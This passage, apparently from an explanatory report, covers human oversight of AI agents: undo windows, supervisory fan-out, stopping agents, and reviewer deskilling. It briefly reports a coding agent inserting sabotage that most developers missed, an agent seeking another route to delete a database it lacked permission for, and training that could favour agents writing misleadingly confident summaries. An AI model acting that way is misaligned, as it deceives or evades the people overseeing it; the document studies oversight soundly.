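People seem to like working in parallel with an agent. Shao and colleagues compared their shared workspace with a version in which the person and the agent had to take turns. Professional travel planners and data analysts preferred the version without turns in 70% of comparisons, and one described being able to "step in anytime to guide it". The quality of the results barely differed. The experiment did not measure how often people found and reversed a mistake in time, and the safety of this form of review depends on that.

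#### The undo window

An undo window is the period in which a person can still completely reverse an action. The midnight payment run creates one by delaying payments, and a holding folder for deleted files creates one by keeping the files recoverable. Delay is safer when other people are involved, because a supplier cannot act on an email they have not yet received.

The reviewer has to reach a mistake while it can still be reversed. Suppose the invoice agent makes 125 payments an hour, each reversible for one hour, and one clerk checks 20 an hour in the order they went out. After about 70 minutes, the clerk has checked 24 payments and is an hour behind, so every later payment is already final when the clerk opens it. Checking the newest or riskiest payments first would let the clerk reach them in time, but most payments would still go unchecked. To check them all in time, the company needs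 more clerks or payments that stay reversible until a clerk has checked them.

The agent may also build on a mistake before anyone finds it. If it enters the wrong bank details for a supplier at nine o'clock and pays 12 invoices to that account by ten, correcting the details does not recover the payments. The software has to record which actions depended on which, so that the reviewer can find every action affected by the mistake, and the agent should pause while the reviewer reverses them.

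#### Compensating actions

After the window closes, a person can only take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the first. A refund compensates for a charge, and a credit note for a wrong invoice. When several steps depend on one another, they usually have to be undone in reverse order. An agent that reserved stock, charged a customer and booked a courier would cancel the courier, refund the charge and then release the stock.

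A compensating action seldom restores everything. A refund may leave a bank fee and an annoyed customer, and an overpaid supplier may refuse to return the money. The action can also fail, so someone has to confirm that it worked.

If reviewers catch the same share of errors before and after the action, checking afterwards is cheaper when

error rate × catch rate × cost of reversing a mistake < cost of delay.

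With a 2% error rate, a 60% catch rate and a delay cost of $1 per invoice, the company should let the agent continue only if reversing a mistake costs less than about $83. An overpayment to a regular supplier may cost less than that to reverse, because the company can deduct it from the next bill.

Irreversible actions still need approval beforehand, because finding an error afterwards doesn't undo the loss. If the $400 can't be recovered once the payment leaves, catching the error can at most prevent the next one. Likewise, if an agent emails confidential prices to a competitor, asking the recipient to delete them doesn't make them secret again.

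## Supervisory control: one person directing many agents

Supervisory control lets one person oversee the invoice company's five agents, whereas review-and-approve would need six or seven clerks. But nobody looks at most of the invoices, and the agents keep paying until the supervisor notices a problem and stops them.

### The supervisor's five tasks

Sheridan, who co-wrote the 1978 study of underwater vehicles, divided a supervisor's work into five tasks. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) lists them in their usual order: planning the job, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring its work, intervening when the plan is complete or the computer needs help, and learning from the experience. The supervisor then repeats the cycle.

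| Task | With AI agents | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Set goals, budgets and limits | Pay approved suppliers by the due date, up to a daily limit for each agent |
| Instruct | Write instructions and grant permissions | Agents may pay existing suppliers but cannot change bank details |
| Monitor | Watch dashboards and alerts | Payments per hour, totals per supplier, invoices without a matching order |
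| Intervene | Answer questions, correct or pause agents, reverse their work | Pause an agent that keeps paying the same supplier and withdraw its unreleased payments |
| Learn | Revise the instructions, limits and alerts | Add an alert for repeated payments to one supplier |

Much of the supervisor's control comes from the first two tasks, which come before the agents start. Changing an instruction can improve or spoil the work of all five agents at once.

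Monitoring is harder, because the supervisor mostly sees what the dashboard shows, and signs of progress can mislead. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end. Likewise, an agent that pays duplicate invoices will raise the count of invoices processed. The dashboard therefore also needs figures from outside the agent, such as bank records.

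A supervisor may accept an agent's harmful work even after a correct warning. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code. The supervisor's job can be difficult because the agents do everything else, one of the effects that Bainbridge (1983) called ironies of automation.

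### Fan-out: how many agents one person can direct

Fan-out is the number of agents that one person can direct without neglecting any of them. The measure comes from robotics, and Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly how long a person must then spend on the robot.

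fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

Suppose an agent works unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a person's attention. The agent takes up 4 of every 24 minutes, or a sixth of the person's time, so one person can direct six such agents.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) gives the same formula as one plus neglect time divided by interaction time, which makes the reasoning easier to see. While one agent works alone for 20 minutes, the person can spend 4 minutes on each of five others before the first needs attention again.

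A seventh agent would add nothing, because the person can restart only one agent every four minutes. An average of five agents would be running with either six or seven, and with seven, each agent would wait four minutes in every round.

#### The cost of regaining context

The four minutes must include everything the person does for the agent. Olsen and Goodrich divide this into choosing which robot to help, finding out its situation, deciding what it should do and turning that decision into an instruction. If the person needs another two minutes to work out what an agent has been doing, the total rises to six and fan-out drops to 26 ÷ 6, or about 4.3, so the person can direct only four agents. Olsen and Goodrich think regaining context is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

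Saving those two minutes would bring fan-out back to six. Otherwise, the agents would have to work unattended for 30 minutes instead of 20 to reach the same number. A clear summary of each agent's progress may therefore increase fan-out as much as making the agents considerably more independent.

Olsen and Goodrich also warn against pursuing long neglect times for their own sake, since slowing a robot down lets a person ignore it for longer. If the agents took 40 minutes over the same jobs and still needed 4 minutes of attention, the formula would give 11 agents per person, but those 11 would finish the same number of jobs per hour as the original six.

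A company can also measure fan-out directly. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the overall results stop improving, or giving someone more robots than they can handle and counting how many perform acceptably on average. For AI agents, the company should count correct work, because unattended agents may still produce plenty of output.

### Where the formula fails

The formula gives an upper bound. It assumes that the agents are identical and independent, that no two need help at the same time, and that the person knows immediately when one needs help.

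#### Agents with different needs

For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues ask whether each robot can work alone for as long as the person needs to deal with the others. Suppose one person directs three agents:

| Agent | Works alone for | Then needs | Share of the person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 20% |
| Invoices | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 17% |
| Customer messages | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 17% |

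On average, the agents together take up only a little over half of the person's time. But the contract and invoice agents can keep the person busy for 19 minutes in a row, and the message agent can work alone for only 10, so customers will sometimes wait.

#### Agents that need help at once

Identical agents can also delay each other by needing help at the same time. Suppose four agents each work alone for an average of 20 minutes and then need an average of 6 minutes of attention, with both times varying as widely as the review times in the clerk's queue. An agent that needs help waits an average of nearly six minutes before the person gets to it. About 2.5 of the four agents are running at any time, compared with 3.1 if their requests for help never overlapped.

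Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes the time a drone spends in the queue and the time before the operator notices it needs attention. An average wait of four minutes would reduce the number of agents in the example from 4.3 to 3.

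Cummings and Mitchell tested the change with people who each supervised four simulated military drones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mostly because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. Even with highly automated drones that mainly needed people for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. These percentages are specific to that simulation, but the same cuts would reduce six agents to about two or four.

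They also cite research in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, a person should take on four agents instead of six if each needs 4 minutes of attention, and three instead of four if each needs 6 minutes.

#### Agents that hide trouble

Neglect time ends when an agent's work stops being acceptable, which may be long before the agent asks for help. If an agent misreads its instructions after 5 minutes and keeps working for another 15, its neglect time in that run was 5 minutes. If it needs 6 minutes of attention, the formula gives a fan-out of 1.8. A company that measures only how long its agents run between questions will therefore overestimate how many one person can direct.

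Good average performance can hide serious mistakes. An experiment by Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan compared four levels of automated help for people supervising four drones. The most automated level performed best on several measures, but it also led to drones destroying more friendly targets.

More information did not always help either. Operators performed worst with a display that predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. They tried to use the predictions to perfect the schedule for all four drones, instead of solving the next problem, and became overwhelmed.

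### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

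Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but interruptions may have increased partly because users who turn approval off can no longer stop Claude by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the start. The data were collected before auto mode became the default, so the approval figures describe an older version of the product.

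People interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes, so the interruption rate does not show how many mistakes they caught. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had enough help to continue alone. Claude classified the interruptions, and the study did not measure how many mistakes passed without an interruption.

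Supervising Claude Code also involves exception handling, because Claude asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

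Most turns were too short for one person to direct many agents. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so if each one then needed a minute of attention, a person could direct fewer than two agents at once. Directing several agents depends on the rare long turns. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a later analysis by jellyfishresearch, puts the longest 0.1% at over an hour and finds little supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns.

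#### Running several agents at once

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at the same time. Eight typically ran three, and most ran between two and four. Each developer's maximum was usually between three and eight, although one described handing small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud. These numbers are close to what the fan-out formula gives for short working times, but the developers chose them by habit, and nobody measured whether they were the best.

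The developers often started a second agent because they were waiting for the first, and then had to remember what each one was doing. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens so that they could see every agent at a glance, but they still missed errors and requests for help. One developer would return to an agent and find that "it's stuck there". Another found that when agents worked on overlapping parts of the same code, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

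A supervisor cannot read everything the agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about five. One agent therefore writes six to nine times faster than a person can read, and three agents together write about 20 to 26 times faster.

To make supervision easier, Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, which works alongside a developer's existing tools. Before the agents start, it proposes which tasks can run together and which must wait because they change the same files. It then keeps a summary of each agent's work, and its dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

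Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running several agents, worked on two small software projects with six tasks each. They had 20 minutes per project and used ParallelPilot for one of them.

| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
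| Noticed when an agent finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt that interventions redirected the agent successfully (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Developers completed tasks 63% faster with ParallelPilot and found it much easier to notice when an agent needed them. Their sense of control and the success of their interventions increased slightly, but these increases could be due to chance. Better dashboards thus seem to help supervisors find problems faster, but the experiment gives no good evidence that they help supervisors solve those problems. One participant, who preferred working without the tool, reported "not thinking as hard" with it.

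The gain in speed is weak evidence of quality. The researchers checked that the finished tasks matched changes in the code, but participants did not have to review or merge those changes, work that takes much of the time in a real company. Some of the improvement may also have come from the advice in a five-minute video about how to supervise agents, which participants watched before using ParallelPilot. Of the eight people who used the tool first, six said they later applied what they had learned when working without it.

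### When intervening helps or harms

Noticing a problem is only useful if the supervisor's correction improves the result. Crandall and colleagues point out that a person's involvement can lower a robot's performance. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how interventions affect AI agents, but the supervisors were also AI models, so the results can't show how well people would do.

The agents handled refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the agent's work so far and could allow the action or replace it. The supervisor could replace only one action per job, after which the agent continued alone.

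To measure the effect, Canale and Soulis returned the simulation to the moment of the intervention. They ran it five times with the supervisor's action and five times with the agent's original action, then compared how often the agent succeeded. The comparison excludes any success the agent would have had anyway on a second attempt.

Five supervisors each watched 87 jobs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. On the failing jobs, their interventions raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. They also intervened in one to eight of the good jobs, with almost no effect on the outcome. After subtracting five points for every interruption, Canale and Soulis found an average benefit of 18 to 29 points per job.

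That benefit depends on the share of jobs that were failing, which was 71% in this test. In ordinary work, most interruptions would fall on jobs that were going well. With the same five-point penalty, the supervisor that raised eight false alarms would do more harm than good if fewer than about 3% of jobs were failing, and the invoice agent's error rate is 2%. The 3% estimate is rough because it relies on only 25 good jobs, but it shows why a supervisor who helps unreliable agents by stepping in readily can be a nuisance to reliable ones.

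The good jobs were also unusually hard to spoil, since Canale and Soulis kept only those in which the agent succeeded at least 80% of the time when restarted. In another part of the study, models saw a complete failed job and had to choose one action to change. In one case, the agent's email to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. Most models corrected the email, and the agent then nearly always succeeded. One model instead changed the amount of the refund issued just before the email. The agent succeeded in three of five attempts with the original refund, but in none with the changed amount.

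Timing also made a difference for one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Its corrections raised the success rate by 45 points when it reviewed the failed jobs afterwards, but by only 31 points when it supervised the same jobs live. During live supervision, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear gap. Still, a company that chooses supervisors, human or AI, for how well they explain past failures may not get the ones who are best at preventing new ones.

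### A software port and a fleet of taxis

In the largest jobs under one supervisor, something other than the supervisor can check the work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervised Claude in converting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The conversion covered about 535,000 lines of code and took 11 days.

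The engineer could not realistically have read all of it. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. Even at 40 lines a minute, reading all 535,000 lines once would have taken 20 hours a day for all 11 days, not counting time spent directing agents.

The port was well suited to supervisory control because the old program defined what the new one should do, and strong tests could reveal where the two differed. The tests let the engineer focus on failures instead of searching for them, though the finished code still needs review because tests miss whatever they do not cover. Paying suppliers has no equivalent set of tests. A company can test whether an agent matched an invoice to an order, but no test suite can establish whether the goods in a disputed delivery were damaged.

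Waymo's driverless taxis combine supervisory control with exception handling. The cars drive themselves, and remote assistants respond when a car requests help. This allows a high fan-out if requests are rare. If each car needed one minute of help every two hours, the formula would allow 121 cars per assistant. However, a flood or a power cut could cause hundreds of cars in the same city to request help at once, and most would have to wait.

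Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, according to Fortune's article that month, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. The article does not establish whether the cars requested help, but a car that mistakes a closed road for an open one has nothing to trigger a request. Someone has to watch for such cases separately, for instance by comparing the cars' routes with a list of current closures.

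Waymo responded by pausing driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. A supervisor of office agents likewise needs to be able to stop one kind of work everywhere without shutting down the rest.

### Stopping in time

When something goes wrong, the damage keeps growing until the agents stop. If every action causes a similar loss, the total is roughly

harmful actions per minute × loss per action × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop).

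Suppose a faulty update gives the five invoice agents the wrong bank details for every supplier. The agents together make 125 payments an hour, and each wrong payment costs the company $400. The supervisor takes 30 minutes to notice the problem and 10 minutes to decide it is serious, and the pause takes 2 minutes to reach every agent.

| How the company stops the agents | Time from fault to stop | Wrong payments | Loss |
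|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor notices unusual totals | 42 minutes | About 88 | $35,000 |
| An alert after 5 minutes, then the supervisor decides | 17 minutes | About 35 | $14,000 |
| Software pauses the agents after 5 minutes | 7 minutes | About 15 | $5,800 |

Noticing the fault takes most of the 42 minutes and stopping takes only 2, so a faster stop button alone would save little. Cummings and Mitchell estimate that a drone operator who has lost track of events may take seconds to minutes to recognise a problem. With office agents it could take much longer, since a wrong payment may look normal until a supplier complains.

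Agents can work so fast that any human response is too slow. If the agents worked through a backlog 20 times as fast, the supervisor in the first row would lose $700,000 in the same 42 minutes. Even a supervisor who noticed, decided and stopped everything within one minute would let through about 42 wrong payments. Fast agents therefore need limits that take effect without the supervisor. A maximum number of payments per hour caps how quickly losses can grow, and a daily spending limit caps the total for the day however long the supervisor takes.

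#### What a pause has to do

Like approval rules, a pause belongs in the software that runs the agent's tools, because that software can block every new action. The pause also has to apply to any other agents that the first one has started. Payments already on their way to the bank may still go through, so the supervisor needs a list of them.

The company must decide in advance what state an agent should leave its work in when it pauses. An unpaid invoice can usually wait, but a taxi can't just stop in a traffic lane, and a half-finished database change can leave customers' records inconsistent. Cummings and Mitchell note that designers can program most robots and vehicles with a contingency plan for when nobody attends to them, although the mission may suffer. For an invoice agent, the plan could be to finish recording any payment it has already sent, start no new payments and keep its place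 in the queue.

#### Rollback with several agents

Rollback returns files or records to an earlier saved state. Canale and Soulis could restore their simulated shop exactly because they had recorded every action and the simulation always responded the same way. A company can restore its own files and databases from saved copies, but it cannot use them to reverse payments or recall sent emails.

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken by agents using its models through its public API are irreversible. Agents act so often that even this small share, about 80 in every 10,000 actions, could add up to many irreversible actions. The estimate is also an average across very different jobs, and nearly half of the actions are in software engineering. An agent that sends payments or writes to customers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions than one that edits code.

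Rollback is harder with several agents because a mistake by one can spread into the others' work, so the supervisor may have to pause and check agents that made no mistake. Some of the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed avoided conflicts by giving each agent its own copy of the code. This also simplifies rollback, since a developer can discard one agent's copy without touching the others, as long as nobody has merged it.

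## Keeping reviewers able to judge over months and years

A supervisor who has to pause five agents and sort out their payments needs to know how supplier invoices work and what the agents were doing that morning. People learn both by doing the work, which the agents have taken over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

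### Bainbridge's ironies

Skills fade without use, so experienced operators who have spent years watching an automatic process may perform like beginners when they have to take over. They usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than normal. They also need to know the current state of the process, and that takes time to learn. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what was happening, but someone responding to a sudden alarm hasn't had that preparation.

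The first people to supervise an automated system have often done the job by hand, but their successors won't have. Bainbridge suggests that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

With AI agents, reviewers are likely to lose their ability to judge in a different way under each pattern. An approver still sees every invoice, but may stop reading them after months of correct ones. Requiring some activity on each case doesn't guarantee attention, since plant operators could copy readings into a log without noticing what the numbers were. A clerk who handles exceptions sees only the 100 unusual invoices each day and may forget what each supplier's normal invoices look like, which makes an altered account number harder to notice. A supervisor sees totals and loses track of the details behind them. In parallel work, a clerk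 who splits the job with an agent loses practice in the agent's share, while a clerk who processes the same invoices separately stays in practice.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

One measure of colonoscopy quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. Their 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, then worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the software arrived. The share with an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, as Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

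The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Zhou points out that it did not report how long doctors inspected the bowel, and that it is unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. Women made up 62% of patients before and 55% after, but doctors find more adenomas in men, so this difference should have raised the later figure. The decline remained after adjustment for sex and age.

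*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with two other measures, which did not fall significantly. Neither is strong evidence against it. Adenomas per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which matches the relative fall in the main result, though the drop could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a drop of almost half.

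In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have moved their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

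*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whereas the Polish study counted those with an adenoma.

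| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After they stopped using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group became significantly worse. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. But their trial can't rule out a lasting loss, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

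The Polish conditions are closer to those in a company. If an agent or an automated reviewer breaks down, the staff who take over will have been using it until that moment.

### Programmers and office workers

The nearest evidence for invoice clerks comes from a 2018 study of accountants, described in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Scientific American). The group had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. By contrast, *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites field evidence that customer-support staff kept part of their productivity gains when their AI system went down, perhaps because they had learned from its suggestions.

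People new to a task face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a task with an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which reviewers of agents' work have to do. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to elite international contests. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that the effect depends on whether people use AI to replace practice or to add to it.

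Short experiments give mixed results on how well people perform immediately after they stop using AI. In one comparison from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI then solved 78% of problems unaided, compared with 85% for people who had not. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm, and neither did the study of law students reported in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. These experiments provide little evidence about reviewers who have worked with an agent for a year.

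A company therefore needs to test its own staff with the agent switched off. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores while using AI were systematically higher than their later scores without it.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A company can test the people who review its agent's work in the same way. Suppose the invoice company plants five wrong invoices a day among the 1,000 its clerks review. If the clerks catch 60 of the 100 errors planted over 20 working days, their catch rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 69%. That is well above the 25% at which review pays for itself. The extra reviews take five hours a month and cost $200.

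Small changes are harder to detect. If the clerks catch only 50 of the next 100, the drop could still be due to chance, because two monthly figures of this kind must differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Each of the seven clerks sees only about 14 planted errors a month, which is too few to judge one clerk's work.

The company also has to count the correct invoices that clerks reject, since a clerk who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a standard measure that combines the two:

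sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A clerk who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct invoices has a sensitivity of about 1.9. If the clerk later catches 80% but rejects 20% of correct invoices, sensitivity falls to about 1.7. The clerk has become stricter but slightly worse at telling good invoices from bad.

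Planted errors can give a misleading catch rate if they differ from the agent's own errors. Suppose clerks catch 90% of misread amounts but only 20% of altered bank details. A company that plants equal numbers of each will measure a catch rate of 55%. If nine in ten of the agent's real errors involve bank details and the rest are misread amounts, the true rate is 27%. Clerks may also learn to recognise the planted errors, for example because they all come from invented suppliers.

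Planting 100 errors a day would raise the share of wrong invoices from 2% to about 11%, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. That may be a good reason to plant many, as it was for the students who searched for a rare letter T, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues. Planting many errors also makes the agent look less reliable than it is. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, and cited a study in which people made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Telling clerks about each planted error right after their decision should limit the loss of trust.

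The software must block a planted payment even if a clerk approves it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed planted cases as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the results to score performance.

### Breaks, rotation and unaided work

According to vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. This limit applies more directly to a supervisor watching a dashboard than to a clerk who makes a decision every three minutes. The supervisor should rely on alarms and do other work between them. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions, but that experiment did not test breaks. Any fixed session limit for approvers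 is therefore a guess, which each company should check by measuring how many planted errors its approvers catch.

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, including between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Switching between those versions also gives people practice. They collect such measures from earlier research on automation and add some new ones, but do not test them on people who oversee agents.

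Aviation and nuclear power already require minimum amounts of practice. Under the American rules, as Gan and Gan describe them, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a test every year and practise specified emergencies. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

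Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. This supports regular practice, although pilots who fly more often may differ in other ways. Another study found that pilots who relied on automation retained their skill at handling the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. That is discouraging for office work, which depends almost entirely on thinking skills.

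Unaided work may not be enough. The Polish doctors continued to do hundreds of colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If the fall was real, the cause may have been attention or motivation as much as lack of practice. Practice should therefore come with a test of whether it works. The US aviation regulator encouraged manual flying in 2013, but government auditors found in 2016 that it was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did it.

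The invoice company could have its exceptions clerk spend an hour a week processing ordinary invoices from the original documents, without seeing the agent's entries. The clerk would stay familiar with normal cases, and comparing the two sets of entries would reveal errors that no exception rule had flagged.

### Judging first and having time to refuse

Reviewers who record their own decision before they see the agent's can't simply adopt its answer. In the breast-screening experiment, radiologists who saw the first reader's marks often missed the same cancers that reader had missed. Judging every invoice first would duplicate the agent's work and remove most of the time saved, so it makes more sense to do this for a random sample and the largest payments. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers a short question when an action has no separate answer to work out, such as a computer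 command. The question could be what assumption the approval rests on. They acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

Reviewers also need enough time to reject work. A clerk who spends three minutes on each invoice can review 160 in an eight-hour day, but only without stopping to deal with problems. If the clerk rejects five invoices and each rejection takes ten extra minutes, the total falls to about 143. The company then needs seven clerks for its 1,000 invoices instead of a little over six. If it sets a target of 160 anyway, every rejection puts the clerk behind. The clerk may then let errors through, as people did in the data-labelling experiment when corrections took extra work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and not letting people approve work they benefit from.

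### Repairing routine review or replacing it

All these measures cost money, and some companies would prefer to remove routine approvals. Mitchell and colleagues oppose treating human review as an add-on. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that developers should give reviewers' needs as much weight as agents' capabilities. On this view, the designers of today's approval prompts gave too little thought to how human attention works, so the prompts' poor results don't prove that people can't oversee agents. Testing and fixed rules can't fully replace reviewers, since nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do wrong.

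They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use reviewers' approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next reviewer's job harder.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan that is already running. They agree only in part that better explanations would help, because explanations can be wrong and reading them takes the same attention that reviewers are running out of.

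Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that human-in-the-loop review "isn't necessarily the gold standard", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing...*. He compared it to alarms in an emergency room. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false ones discipline slips, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. People who can't stay alert when a life is at stake are unlikely to stay alert while reviewing their hundredth database command.

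Amazon instead prohibits destructive actions, sets a maximum level of access for each agent and generates narrower permissions for each task. Every agent has its own identity, so the logs show which employee it acted for, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for the damage it causes. The Next Web notes that none of this is foolproof. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database may look for another way to delete it, though Brandwine said that explaining why the action was banned produced much better results.

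Anthropic has the strongest figures for this side. In its experiment, the automated reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, and the testers refused very few of the dangerous commands it missed. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also favoured auto mode, but it was not randomised.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether the many routine approvals are worth fixing. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and firm limits on what agents may do without approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, and says people will need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* interprets Amazon's response to its shopping-site outages as putting humans back in the loop, although Amazon denied requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes.

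#### The hidden cost of a good automated check

Replacing those approvals may leave a company less prepared if the automated check fails. Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. A better check leaves human skill less to add while the check works, so the organisation has less reason to maintain that skill. In their example, the organisation with the best check detects 99.3% of errors while the check works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest check, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures come from a model with assumed costs, not from measurements.

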